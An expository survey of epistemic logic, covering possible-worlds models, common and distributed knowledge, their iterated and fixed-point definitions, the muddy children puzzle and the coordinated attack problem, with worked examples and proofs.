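# Common knowledge and distributed knowledge, in possible-worlds models and beyond them

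## Knowledge in possible-worlds models, and what a different model would have to preserve

Epistemic logic studies knowledge and belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), its modern form began with Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951. Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) then introduced the interpretation of knowledge that most people in the field still use, on which someone knows something when her information rules out every possibility in which it is false.

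Much of the later work concerns groups. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on indefinitely. It is distributed knowledge when the members could work it out by pooling what they know. The philosopher David Lewis studied common knowledge in a 1969 book on conventions, and the economist Robert Aumann gave it a mathematical form in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses introduced distributed knowledge, which they first called implicit knowledge. The standard definitions of both notions assume Hintikka's picture of knowledge. That picture fits real people badly in some respects, and researchers have proposed many others, which raises the question of whether the two group notions still make sense when the picture changes.

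### Three states of knowledge in a group

Suppose Ann e-mails Bob that they will meet for dinner on the first Sunday of August, and Bob reads the message that evening. Both now know the plan, and logicians write E for "everyone knows". But Ann does not know that Bob knows, because he might not have opened his mail. If Bob replies and Ann reads the reply, she knows that he knows, but he cannot tell whether she has read it. Van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), who give this example in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, recommend a phone call. A call at once gives Ann and Bob common knowledge, written C, which means that both know the plan, both know that both know it, and so on. In Aumann's example, an event becomes common knowledge between two people without any conversation if both are present when it happens and see each other there.

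*Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) illustrates distributed knowledge, written D, with an example. Alice has learned that Bob loves one of two women, Carol or Susan, while Charlie knows only that it isn't Carol. Neither knows whom Bob loves, but together they know enough to conclude that it is Susan. The book also describes common knowledge as what "any fool" knows, a phrase from John McCarthy, and distributed knowledge as what a wise man would know if he knew everything each member knows. So C implies E, E implies that any given member knows, and a member's knowing implies D. None of the converses holds in general.

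### Worlds, events and partitions

A possible-worlds model, also called a Kripke model, has a set of worlds and, for each agent, an accessibility relation on those worlds. Each world is one way things could be, described in as much detail as the problem requires. World v is accessible to an agent from world w if her information at w doesn't rule out v. She knows a proposition at w when it is true at every world accessible to her from w.

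Fagin and colleagues illustrate this with a deck of three cards, A, B and C. Two players take one card each and the third card stays face down, so there are six possible worlds. Say player 1 holds A and player 2 holds B. Two worlds are accessible to player 1, the actual one and the one in which player 2 holds C. He therefore knows that he has A and that player 2 has B or C, but not which. The model still needs worlds that player 1 has ruled out. Player 2 may hold C, as far as player 1 knows, and in that case player 2 would think it possible that player 1 holds B. Without a world where player 1 holds B, the model could not describe what player 1 thinks player 2 may be thinking.

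Economists usually describe the same thing without sentences. They call the worlds states and work with events. An event is a set of states, and it stands for the proposition true in exactly those states. "And" becomes the overlap of two sets, and "not" becomes the complement, written ¬e here. Knowledge becomes an operator K, a function that takes each event to the event that the agent knows it. If P(s) is the set of states accessible from s, the definition is

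K(e) = {s : P(s) ⊆ e}.

K(e) is an event, so we can apply another knowledge operator to it. For example, K₁(K₂(e)) is the event that agent 1 knows that agent 2 knows e.

In the card game, one world is accessible from another for a player exactly when he holds the same card in both. Accessibility is then an equivalence relation, because every world is accessible from itself (reflexivity), any world accessible from a second also has the second accessible from it (symmetry), and a world that can be reached through a series of accessible worlds is also accessible directly (transitivity). An equivalence relation divides the worlds into separate cells. The agent can tell which cell she is in but cannot tell the worlds within it apart. Economists call this division a partition. Each partition corresponds to exactly one equivalence relation, so the two descriptions are equivalent.

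A small example will be useful for calculation. There are nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9, and two agents:

| | Cells |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 | {1,2,3}, {4,5,6}, {7,8,9} |
| Agent 2 | {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8}, {9} |

Suppose the actual state is 1. Agent 1's cell is {1,2,3}, so she knows an event if and only if it contains 1, 2 and 3. She knows that the state is at most 3 but not that it is odd, because her cell includes 2. Agent 2's cell is {1,2,3,4}, so he knows that the state is at most 4 but not that it is at most 3. Any event that contains his cell also contains hers, so at state 1 agent 1 knows everything that agent 2 knows, and more.

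The operators give the same answers for all states at once. Let e be the event {1,2,3,4}. Then K₂(e) = {1,2,3,4}, while K₁(e) = {1,2,3}, because agent 1's cell {4,5,6} contains 5 and 6, which are not in e. At state 1, agent 1 also knows which cell agent 2 is in, since 1, 2 and 3 all belong to {1,2,3,4}. Agent 2 does not know agent 1's cell, because he cannot rule out state 4, where she would be in {4,5,6}. None of this depends on the equal probabilities, which matter only for questions about how likely an agent thinks an event is.

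### The usual axioms

Most of the theory depends on four principles. In the table, φ and ψ are sentences, e and f are events, and the last column gives the condition on the accessibility relation that makes each principle hold.

| Principle | For sentences | For events | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth: whatever an agent knows is true | Kφ → φ | K(e) ⊆ e | reflexive |
| Closure: an agent who knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, knows ψ | (Kφ ∧ K(φ → ψ)) → Kψ | K(e) ∩ K(¬e ∪ f) ⊆ K(f) | none |
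| Positive introspection: an agent knows what she knows | Kφ → KKφ | K(e) ⊆ K(K(e)) | transitive |
| Negative introspection: an agent knows what she does not know | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | ¬K(e) ⊆ K(¬K(e)) | Euclidean: worlds accessible from the same world are accessible from each other |

Positive introspection follows from transitivity. Suppose the agent knows e at s, and let t be any world accessible from s. By transitivity, every world accessible from t is also accessible from s, and so lies in e. She therefore knows e at t, and since t was arbitrary, she knows at s that she knows e. Negative introspection follows from the Euclidean condition. Suppose she does not know e at s. Then some world u outside e is accessible from s. If t is any world accessible from s, the Euclidean condition makes u accessible from t, so she does not know e at t either. She therefore knows at s that she does not know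 e. Equivalence relations meet all the conditions, and logicians call the resulting system S5.

Almost everyone accepts the principle that whatever is known is true, but the introspection principles are more disputed. Hintikka accepted positive introspection and rejected negative introspection. On his account, a world where the agent has learned something more is an alternative to her present world, but her present world is not an alternative to that one, because she knows less in it, so the relation is not symmetric. Timothy Williamson argues that even positive introspection fails when knowledge comes from slightly inexact observation.

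Negative introspection also makes it hard to model people who wrongly believe they know something. By the truth principle, nobody knows a falsehood, so by negative introspection everybody knows that she does not know it. If people also believe what they know and never believe contradictions, no one can wrongly believe that she knows something, a result the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Frans Voorbraak. But people are sometimes confidently wrong. Fagin and colleagues hold that there is no single right model of knowledge, and they use S5 where it suits the application, as it does for players who work out everything their cards imply.

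### Logical omniscience

Closure holds whatever the relation is, and so does the rule that agents know whatever is true at every world. Together, the two rules make K a monotone operator, so if e is contained in f, whoever knows e knows f. The agents are logically omniscient, meaning that they know every logical truth and every consequence of what they know.

Possible-worlds models assume that every agent knows every statement that is true in all possible worlds, which is a strong assumption about anybody. Take a very large number that is the product of two primes. The statement that names its two factors is true in every possible world, so as an event it is the set of all states, the same event as "1 + 1 = 2", and every agent in every such model knows it. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, raise this case as a problem for a security researcher who wants to reason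 about an attacker because the attacker cannot factor the number. They raise a similar worry about game theory, where players may be unable to compute an equilibrium.

Hintikka granted in 1962 that a person can know p and fail to see that p entails q, particularly when the two are complicated. He suggested that the logic describes which claims are defensible given what she knows. Fagin and colleagues similarly read "she knows it" as "it follows from her information". On that reading, omniscience does little harm when an outside observer is describing the agents, but it becomes a problem when an agent has to act on what she knows, because she must then be able to work out what follows from her information.

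Halpern and Pucella compare four ways to repair the possible-worlds model. The first lists the sentences an agent knows at each world. The second requires that she be aware of a sentence, as well as that it be true in all accessible worlds. The third gives her an algorithm and counts her as knowing whatever it answers "Yes" to. The fourth lets her consider impossible worlds, where the laws of logic fail. In the most general form of each approach, any finite list of sentences has a model in which the agent knows exactly those sentences. As a result, no axiom about knowledge holds in all such models, not even the axiom that whatever is known is true. In the awareness and impossible-worlds versions, requiring the agent to consider at least one genuinely possible world prevents her from knowing sentences that contradict one another. The standard results about C and D depend on properties of K,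 so a model that guarantees none of those properties does not guarantee the results either.

### Three departures from the standard model

The mildest departure keeps the worlds but weakens the relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Example of a Nonpartitional Knowledge function* uses the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog does nothing in the night-time. There are two worlds, one with a break-in and one without. If there is a break-in, the dog barks and Watson knows what has happened. If there is none, the dog is silent, and Watson leaves both worlds open because he draws no conclusion from silence. In the quiet world he does not know that there was a break-in. He also does not know that he does not know, because one of the worlds he leaves open is the one where he would know. The relation is reflexive and transitive but not symmetric, so it does not partition the worlds.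 Geanakoplos, in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, extends decision theory and game theory to agents who make this general kind of error in processing information. All such agents are still logically omniscient, because closure holds whatever the relation is.

A further step is to keep the states but drop the relation. We can then let K be any function from events to events, or derive knowledge from a body of evidence, which is itself a collection of events. Closure can now fail, since an agent may know an event e without knowing a larger event f that e entails. But two sentences true in exactly the same states still express the same event, so she cannot know one without knowing the other, and the factoring problem is only half solved.

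The most radical approach starts with the sentences an agent has stored, the justifications or proofs she possesses, or her local state, rather than taking worlds as basic. Worlds may then be constructed from these. Samet (1990) builds each state as a set of propositions, some of them about what the agents know, and derives the information structure from the relations among the propositions. When his agents are ignorant of their own ignorance, that structure is not a partition, so his model has something in common with Watson's. These departures overlap in other ways too. An awareness model, for instance, keeps both the worlds and the relation and adds a list of sentences.

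### Tests for a redefinition

Someone who changes the model has to say again what common and distributed knowledge are. The standard model suggests what to check. Write Eⁿ for "everyone knows" applied n times. For common knowledge:

- It should imply Eⁿ for every n.
- When it holds, everyone should know that it holds.
- In ordinary possible-worlds models it should coincide with the standard notion, which is truth in every world reachable by any chain of the members' accessibility relations.

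For distributed knowledge:

- It should include whatever any single member knows.
- It should not shrink when new members join.
- The members should be able to learn it by sharing what they know.
- In ordinary models it should coincide with the standard notion, which is truth in every world that no member can rule out.

There are reasons to doubt most of these tests, and failing one does not refute a definition. Ann and Bob, talking on the phone, surely have common knowledge in the ordinary sense, though neither could follow "everyone knows" nested fifty deep. If they know only what they can grasp, perhaps we should give up the first test. Requiring that the pool never shrink when someone joins is natural for knowledge, which is always true, but much less natural for beliefs based on fallible evidence, because a newcomer may bring a good reason to give one up.

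Even in the standard model, it is problematic to equate distributed knowledge with what a group's members could learn by sharing what they know. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe two models where each member knows exactly the same sentences in both, but a fact p is distributed knowledge in only one. It is hard to see what the members could say to each other that would lead them to p in that model but not in the other.

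Agreement with the standard notion is the least controversial test, but it is a weak one, because definitions that differ greatly in other cases can all agree when every agent has a partition.

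## Three definitions of common knowledge and why they agree in the standard model

Long before anyone defined common knowledge, David Hume argued in 1740 that people can coordinate only if each knows what to expect of the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), the sociologist Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical analysis in a 1967 technical report, which he published in 1969. Lewis's book on conventions also came out in 1969. Writers usually credit Lewis with the idea of an endless hierarchy, in which one person knows that another knows that a third knows, and so on, although he derived the hierarchy from a definition based on a finite set of reasons to believe. In 1972 Stephen Schiffer wrote the hierarchy in the notation of epistemic logic. Aumann opens *Agreeing to disagree* with the same hierarchy for two people, but his formal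 definition uses only their partitions, without levels of knowledge.

In *Three Views of Common Knowledge* (1988), the logician Jon Barwise distinguished an iterated, a fixed-point and a shared-environment account, and argued that no two of them are equivalent. By the 1980s most people who worked on the subject took these definitions to be interchangeable. They do coincide in possible-worlds models, but the proof depends on a property of knowledge that other models may lack.

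### Iteration, fixed point and shared situation

On the iterated account, common knowledge is simply all the finite levels of "everyone knows" taken together. For an event e,

C(e) = E(e) ∩ E²(e) ∩ E³(e) ∩ …

Schiffer's definition instead lists strings of knowers: Ann knows that Bob knows, Bob knows that Ann knows that Bob knows, and so on. In a possible-worlds model, this is equivalent to the definition that iterates E. With two agents, E²(e) is the intersection of K₁K₁(e), K₁K₂(e), K₂K₁(e) and K₂K₂(e), so it holds exactly when every string of length two holds. The same reasoning applies to longer strings.

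The fixed-point account is circular on purpose. Common knowledge of e is a proposition X that holds exactly when everyone knows both e and X:

X = E(e ∩ X).

This equation can have several solutions, each a fixed point of the function that takes X to E(e ∩ X). If only truths can be known, the impossible event ∅ is always a solution, because nobody can know a contradiction. Common knowledge of e is therefore defined as the greatest fixed point, the weakest proposition that solves the equation. A greatest fixed point always exists when E is monotone.

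The shared-situation account goes back to an informal proposal by the philosopher Gilbert Harman in 1977. Suppose a waiter spills gravy on a guest's gown and tells her, "It was my fault." From then on they are in a situation s with three parts: the waiter was at fault, the waiter knows they are in s, and the guest knows they are in s. Read literally, s is a set that contains itself a few levels down, which the axiom of foundation in standard set theory forbids. Barwise modelled such situations in a set theory that replaces this axiom with one that allows such sets. Luc Lismont later connected this construction with modal logic in a paper also called *Common Knowledge* (1995).

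Barwise thought that the fixed-point definition best captures the ordinary notion of common knowledge, and that shared situations help explain how people use it. He also held that the assumptions needed to make the iterated and fixed-point definitions equivalent are false of knowledge, though not so implausible for merely having information, at least in finite situations. This fits the weaker reading of Hintikka's models, on which K stands for what follows from an agent's information.

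### Reachable worlds

In a possible-worlds model, a fact is common knowledge among a group at world w when it is true at every world reachable from w. A world v is reachable from w if a chain of one or more steps leads from w to v, where each step follows the accessibility relation of some member of the group. Different steps may use different members' relations. Reachability is therefore the transitive closure of the union of the members' relations, which is the smallest transitive relation that contains the union.

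The definition by chains agrees with the iterated definition because each E accounts for one step. E(e) holds at w when e is true at every world one step from w, and Eⁿ(e) holds at w when e is true at every world n steps from w. So Eⁿ(e) holds at w for every n exactly when e is true at the end of every chain from w.

Aumann's definition applies when every agent has a partition of the states. A common coarsening is a partition in which each cell is a union of whole cells from every agent's partition. Aumann uses the finest common coarsening, the one with the smallest cells, called the meet. An event is common knowledge at s when it contains the cell of the meet that includes s. That cell is the set of states reachable from s. Any common coarsening must keep a state together with every state that shares a cell with it in some agent's partition, and therefore with every state reachable through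 a chain of such steps. The reachable states already form a union of whole cells for each agent, so the meet's cell contains no other states.

We can try this on the nine-state example, where agent 1 has the cells {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9} and agent 2 has {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}. Let e be the event that the state is not 9. The first row of the table applies K₁ and K₂ to e and takes the overlap of the results. Each later row does the same to the last entry of the row above.

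| Level n | Agent 1 knows the previous level | Agent 2 knows the previous level | Eⁿ(e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1,2,3,4,5,6} | {1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8} | {1,2,3,4,5,6} |
| 2 | {1,2,3,4,5,6} | {1,2,3,4} | {1,2,3,4} |
| 3 | {1,2,3} | {1,2,3,4} | {1,2,3} |
| 4 | {1,2,3} | ∅ | ∅ |

At state 1, everyone knows that everyone knows that everyone knows that the state is not 9. The fourth level fails because of the chain 1, 4, 5, 7, 9, so it is not common knowledge that the state is not 9. At state 1, agent 2 thinks the state may be 4. If it were 4, agent 1 would think it might be 5. If it were 5, agent 2 would think it might be 7, and if it were 7, agent 1 would think it might be 9. Both agents know at state 1 that the state is neither 7 nor 9, but they cannot rule out this chain of suppositions about each other. Aumann's method gives the same answer directly. The overlapping cells link all nine states,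 so the meet has a single cell and the agents have common knowledge only of the event that contains every state.

Suppose instead that agent 2 could tell state 4 from the first three, so that his cells were {1,2,3}, {4,5,6,7,8} and {9}. This breaks the chain from 1 to 9. The meet now has the cells {1,2,3} and {4,5,6,7,8,9}, so at state 1 it is common knowledge that the state is at most 3, and therefore not 9.

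A statement can hold to very many levels without being common knowledge. In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, a message arrives either at once or after one second, and this is common knowledge. Suppose it leaves and arrives at noon. The receiver thinks it may have left a second before noon. If it had, the sender would have thought it might have arrived a second before noon, and in that case the receiver would have thought it might have left two seconds before noon. Every two further steps move the departure back another second, so it takes 7,201 steps to reach a world where the message left more than an hour before noon. "It left within the last hour" therefore holds to 7,200 levels but is not common knowledge.

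### Proof that iteration gives the greatest fixed point

Let I be the intersection of E(e), E²(e), E³(e) and so on. The proof that I is the greatest fixed point has two steps.

1. I is a fixed point:

   E(e ∩ I) = E(e ∩ E(e) ∩ E²(e) ∩ …) = E(e) ∩ E²(e) ∩ E³(e) ∩ … = I.

2. I contains every other fixed point. Suppose X = E(e ∩ X). Since E is monotone, X ⊆ E(e) and X ⊆ E(X). If X ⊆ Eⁿ(e) for some n, then applying E to both sides gives E(X) ⊆ Eⁿ⁺¹(e), and so X ⊆ Eⁿ⁺¹(e). By induction X lies inside every level, and hence inside I.

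The middle equality in step 1 uses the possible-worlds model. It requires E to distribute over infinite intersections, meaning that if everyone knows each event on an infinite list, then everyone knows the intersection of those events. In a possible-worlds model this follows immediately, because an agent's accessible states lie inside every event on the list exactly when they lie inside the intersection.

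Step 2 uses only monotonicity, so the fixed point implies every finite level wherever knowledge is monotone. The converse can fail, because someone might know each of infinitely many things without knowing them all together. For this reason, the two definitions are not equivalent in some models of knowledge.

*Belief closure* (Lismont and Mongin, 1995) uses a form of the fixed-point definition. It calls an event belief-closed if everybody believes it at every world where it is true. An event e is common belief at a world if some belief-closed event entails e and everybody believes that belief-closed event at that world. This form is often easier to apply, because finding one such event is enough to show that something is common knowledge, without checking infinitely many levels. Economists, including Paul Milgrom in 1981, had proposed similar definitions earlier. With partitions, the belief-closed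 events are the cells of Aumann's meet and the unions of those cells.

The shared-situation definition can be expressed in the standard model in the same way. Let X be the event that the waiter has admitted his fault to the guest's face. Whenever X happens both of them know it, and X entails that he was at fault, so his being at fault is common knowledge. Conversely, whenever e is common knowledge, the event C(e) can serve as the shared situation, because it is belief-closed and, since knowledge is true, entails e. This translation loses some of the original circularity. X is an ordinary set of worlds that does not contain itself, and the only circularity left is the condition that everyone knows X whenever X is true. The agreement between the three accounts in this model does not refute Barwise's claim that they differ, because his claim concerns a richer theory of situations. Lismont and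 Mongin likewise remark that Aumann's framework is too simple to show any interesting difference between iteration and fixed point.

### The fixed-point axiom and the induction rule

Logicians normally allow only sentences of finite length, so they can't write down the infinite conjunction as a definition of C. They use the circular definition instead. For a sentence φ, the fixed-point axiom is

Cφ → E(φ ∧ Cφ).

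By the fixed-point axiom, if φ is common knowledge (Cφ), then everyone knows φ (Eφ) and everyone knows that φ is common knowledge. Applying the axiom repeatedly gives any finite level of "everyone knows that everyone knows". Everyone knows Cφ, and Cφ implies Eφ, so everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on.

The axiom alone is too weak, because it would still be true if C held nowhere. The induction rule makes C as weak as the axiom permits:

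from φ → E(ψ ∧ φ), infer φ → Cψ.

If everyone knows both φ and ψ whenever φ is true, the rule lets us conclude that ψ is common knowledge whenever φ is true. For example, let φ be "Ann and Bob are on the phone and she has just told him the plan", and let ψ be the plan. If both of them always know when they are in this situation, the plan is common knowledge between them whenever they are in it.

The premise must be a theorem, true at every world and not just the actual one. In the nine-state example, let both φ and ψ be "the state is not 9". At state 1 the premise is true, because the state is not 9 and both agents know it. But the premise is false at state 7, where agent 1 can't rule out 9, which is why the conclusion fails at state 1 too.

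One axiom and one rule, added to the usual axioms for K, are enough to prove every sentence about K and C that is true in all the corresponding models. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues find this somewhat surprising, because the definition of common knowledge is infinite.

Lismont and Mongin show that C has positive introspection even when the individuals lack it, so whatever is common belief is commonly believed to be so. Negative introspection can fail for C even when each individual has perfect insight into his or her own beliefs. Suppose that Bob does not believe p, while Ann wrongly thinks that p is common belief between them. Then p is not common belief, but Ann doesn't believe that it isn't, so it is not common belief that p is not common belief. This failure results from Ann's mistake and does not occur in partition models, where nobody is ever mistaken.

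### Finite sentences, compactness and complexity

For a finite group, "everyone knows φ", written Eφ, is only an abbreviation of "Ann knows φ and Bob knows φ and …". No such abbreviation is possible for common knowledge, C. To prove this, van Ditmarsch and colleagues compare models in which the worlds form a line. One agent can't tell the first world from the second, the other can't tell the second from the third, and so on, alternating to the end. On one line p is false at every world, and on another line of the same length p is true only at the last world.

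Whether a sentence with d nested knowledge operators is true at the first world depends only on worlds at most d steps away. If the lines are longer than that, the sentence has the same truth value at the start of both. But it is common knowledge that p is false at the start of the first line and not at the start of the second. A long enough pair of lines is therefore a counterexample to any finite sentence proposed as a translation of "it is common knowledge that p is false", even if the language also has an operator for distributed knowledge.

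For a similar reason the logic is not compact. A logic is compact if an infinite set of sentences has a model whenever each of its finite subsets has one. Consider the set

Ep, E²p, E³p, …, ¬Cp.

A finite subset contains only finitely many levels, so we can satisfy it with a line of worlds on which p is true as far as those levels extend and false just beyond. The full set has no model, because in a possible-worlds model the levels together imply Cp, and the set also contains ¬Cp.

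A finite proof uses only finitely many premises, and no finite selection from Ep, E²p, E³p, … implies Cp, so no sound system of finite proofs can derive Cp from the infinite list. The axioms are complete for single sentences but not for infinite sets of premises. A few logicians have avoided the problem by allowing infinitely long conjunctions.

C also makes automated reasoning harder. The standard problem is satisfiability, deciding whether a given sentence is true at some world of some model. The table gives its difficulty for agents with partitions, again following van Ditmarsch and colleagues.

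| Language | Difficulty of satisfiability |
|---|---|
| K, one agent | NP-complete, the same as for ordinary propositional logic |
| K, two or more agents | PSPACE-complete |
| K and C, two or more agents | EXPTIME-complete |

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input. EXPTIME is the class that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. A complete problem is one of the hardest in its class. Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so no polynomial-time algorithm can decide every sentence that contains C. These results concern the worst case, where the algorithm must search through all possible models. Checking what is common knowledge in a given finite model is easy, because we only have to follow chains.

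### The muddy children

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) uses a well-known puzzle to explain how levels of knowledge matter in practice. In a group of children, k have mud on their foreheads. Each child sees the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your head." He then repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that she is muddy, and the children answer simultaneously. They are truthful and reason perfectly. The first k − 1 times they all say no, and the kth time all the muddy children say yes.

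If there is one muddy child, she sees no mud on anyone else and answers yes immediately. If there are two, Alice and Bob, both say no at first because each sees mud on the other. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes. He said no, so she is muddy, and Bob reasons the same way. With three, each muddy child reasons that if she were clean, the other two would say yes to the second question. When they say no, she knows she is muddy. The same argument extends to any number of muddy children.

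When k is at least 2, all the children can already see that what the father tells them is true. Yet without his statement, the muddy children would never find out that they are muddy, however often he asked. The proof is by induction on k. If the father has announced nothing and no child is muddy, every child says no every time, since nobody can prove a falsehood. Now suppose that every child also says no every time when k children are muddy. With k + 1 muddy children, each muddy child sees k muddy foreheads and hears only no, exactly as a clean child does when k children are muddy. The clean child could never say yes, so the muddy child cannot either.

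Reachability explains what the father's announcement adds. With three children there are eight possible worlds, one for each combination of muddy and clean. A child can't distinguish two worlds that differ only in her own forehead, so each step along a chain changes one forehead. From a world with k muddy children, it takes k steps to reach the world where everyone is clean, the only world where "at least one child is muddy" is false. Before the father speaks, the children therefore have k − 1 levels of knowledge of that statement and lack the kth. If only Alice and Bob are muddy, both know that someone is muddy, but Alice doesn't know that Bob knows it, because she may be clean, and then Bob would see no mud.

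The announcement separates the all-clean world from the other seven, because the father could not truthfully have made it in that world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three diners who may have barbecue sauce on their faces. Before the announcement, Cathy cannot tell the world where everybody is clean from the one where only she is messy. Afterwards, these two worlds are in separate cells of her partition. The same happens for the other diners, so no chain leads from the remaining seven worlds to the all-clean one, and it is common knowledge that someone is messy. In the children's case, the first round of "no" answers then rules out the worlds with exactly one muddy child, and the second rules out those with exactly two, until each muddy child can rule out every world in which that child is clean.

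The children need less than common knowledge. Halpern and Moses point out that k levels are enough for the muddy children to prove that they are muddy, and k − 1 levels are not. But the father could not have supplied the missing level by telling each child privately that someone is muddy. If at least two children are muddy, every child already knows this, and none would learn anything about what the others know.

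A public announcement works only because the children already have common knowledge that they all know whatever the father says in front of the group, that they are truthful, and that they can reason. Suppose Alice and Bob are the only muddy children, and Alice suspects that Bob wasn't listening. When Bob says no to the first question, he might see mud on her forehead, or he might see no mud and have missed the announcement that someone is muddy. Alice therefore can't tell whether she is muddy.

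## What common knowledge is used to prove: coordination and agreement

The muddy children need only k levels of "everyone knows", but for some tasks no finite number of levels is enough. The best-known example is the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray posed in 1978.

### Coordinated attack

Two divisions of an army are camped on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if both attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone loses. General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn." The messenger normally takes an hour to cross, but he may get lost or the enemy may capture him. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will attack with him, and if no message gets through, neither will attack.

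Suppose the messenger arrives. B now knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows it, so A will not attack. B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. If that arrives, A knows that B knows. But B cannot tell whether it arrived, and he knows that A will not attack without it. Each further delivery adds one level of knowledge, but whoever sent the latest message still cannot tell whether it arrived.

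Halpern and Moses give a proof by induction that no number of deliveries is enough.

1. With no deliveries there is no attack, by assumption.
2. Suppose that k deliveries are never enough, but that the generals could attack after k + 1. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would also attack if it had not. The other general would then have to attack too, since a correct plan never lets one attack alone. So k deliveries would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

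They then reach the same conclusion through common knowledge. In their models, a world is a moment in one possible history of the whole system. An agent cannot tell two moments apart if he has observed the same things up to each. Each general follows a protocol, a rule that determines his actions from what he has observed.

Under any correct protocol, the generals attack only when it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Suppose both are attacking. A's protocol prescribes the same action for the same observations, so he is attacking at every moment he cannot tell apart from this one. Because the protocol is correct, B is attacking at those moments too. So A knows that both are attacking, and by the same argument B knows it. Whenever both are attacking, then, both know it, and by the induction rule it is common knowledge.

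But when delivery is uncertain, messages cannot create common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge at a given time only if it would have been common knowledge at that time had no message arrived. To prove this, Halpern and Moses remove the deliveries one by one, starting with the last. Some member of the group other than the receiver has observed the same things whether or not that message arrived. If a fact is common knowledge, every member knows that it is, and otherwise none does, so removing the delivery does not change what is common knowledge. The same argument applies to the delivery before it, and so on until none are left.

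If no message arrives, the generals do not attack, so an attack is not common knowledge. Therefore, an attack never becomes common knowledge, however many messages arrive, and the generals never attack. Logicians who model knowledge as justified have since redone this argument with explicit terms for the generals' evidence.

*Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) shows that the generals would be unable to attack even if common knowledge required only finitely many levels. Real agents have only finitely many possible internal states, and in a system of such agents common knowledge is equivalent to Eᵏ for some large k. The generals still cannot attack, so some finite level is already out of their reach.

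### Uncertain timing

Common knowledge can fail to arise even when every message is certain to arrive. Halpern and Moses consider a message from R2 to D2 that, as before, arrives either at once or after a fixed delay, here ε seconds, and does not include the time it was sent. After ε seconds, R2 is sure that D2 has the message. D2 must wait ε seconds after receiving it to be sure that R2 knows this, because it may have arrived at once. Each extra level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another ε seconds, so it never becomes common knowledge between them that R2 sent the message.

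Common knowledge cannot build up in this way. Either everyone has it or no one does, so everyone has to acquire it at the same moment. If the delay were exactly ε, both would know that D2 gets the message ε seconds after it leaves, and from then on it would be common knowledge that R2 sent it. With a shared clock, R2 could instead write the sending time on the message, and ε seconds after that time it would be common knowledge that he sent it.

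Real systems always have some uncertainty about clocks and delays. Although Halpern and Moses prove that nothing becomes common knowledge in such systems unless it was common knowledge at the start, people and computers do coordinate. Strictly speaking, the result applies to the muddy children too, because they do not all take in their father's words at exactly the same instant.

One response is to model time less finely. Fagin and colleagues suppose that each child needs between 8 and 10 milliseconds to hear and process a sentence. On a scale of milliseconds, the father's announcement never becomes common knowledge. It does if time advances in rounds, one for each question or answer. A child who sees k muddy foreheads can say no to the first k questions and yes after that. These answers are correct in both models, so the coarser model is good enough for the puzzle, though it would not be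 if the children had to answer at exactly the same instant.

### Weaker forms of coordination

The other response is to require less than perfect simultaneity. Halpern and Moses define three weaker notions of common knowledge by replacing E in the fixed-point equation X = E(φ ∧ X) and again taking the weakest solution.

| Notion | Equation | What replaces "everyone knows φ" |
|---|---|---|
| ε-common knowledge | X = E^ε(φ ∧ X) | Each member knows φ at some time within an interval of length ε that includes the present |
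| Eventual common knowledge | X = E^◇(φ ∧ X) | Each member knows φ at some time in the history, past or future |
| Timestamped common knowledge | X = E^T(φ ∧ X) | Each member knows φ when his or her own clock reads T |

Each notion corresponds to a kind of joint action. If messages always arrive within ε, General A can attack as soon as he sends the order, and B can attack as soon as he receives it. They then attack at most ε apart, and the attack is ε-common knowledge. If messages always arrive but can take any length of time, the generals can still guarantee that if one attacks, the other attacks at some time. Timestamped common knowledge suits systems that work in phases, with the phase number as the clock reading. It implies ε-common knowledge if the clocks never differ by more than ε, and ordinary common knowledge if the clocks always agree.

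None of this solves the original generals' problem, because when messages may never arrive, no protocol can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other will also attack at some point. Halpern and Moses note that the generals could make a joint attack very likely, given suitable assumptions about how often messages get through.

For eventual common knowledge, too, the iterated and fixed-point definitions are not equivalent. Suppose that A favours attacking and delivery is uncertain, but every message and acknowledgement happens to arrive, forever. For every n, there is a time by which the generals have n levels of knowledge that A favours attacking, so every finite level of E^◇ holds from the start. But there is no time at which either general knows all the levels together, and the fixed point never holds. Coordination requires the fixed point, because a general who attacks must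 know at that moment that the other will attack at some time.

### Common knowledge without simultaneity

In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) argue that common knowledge does not require simultaneity. They consider what each person knows at an event that she recognises whenever it happens, such as sending or receiving a message. Suppose a carrier pigeon takes between seven and eight hours to bring Bob a note from Ann, and pigeons always arrive. When Ann sends the note, she knows that Bob will know, when he receives it, that she knew its contents when she sent it, and so on. On their definition, the contents are common knowledge between Ann as she sends the note and Bob as he receives it.

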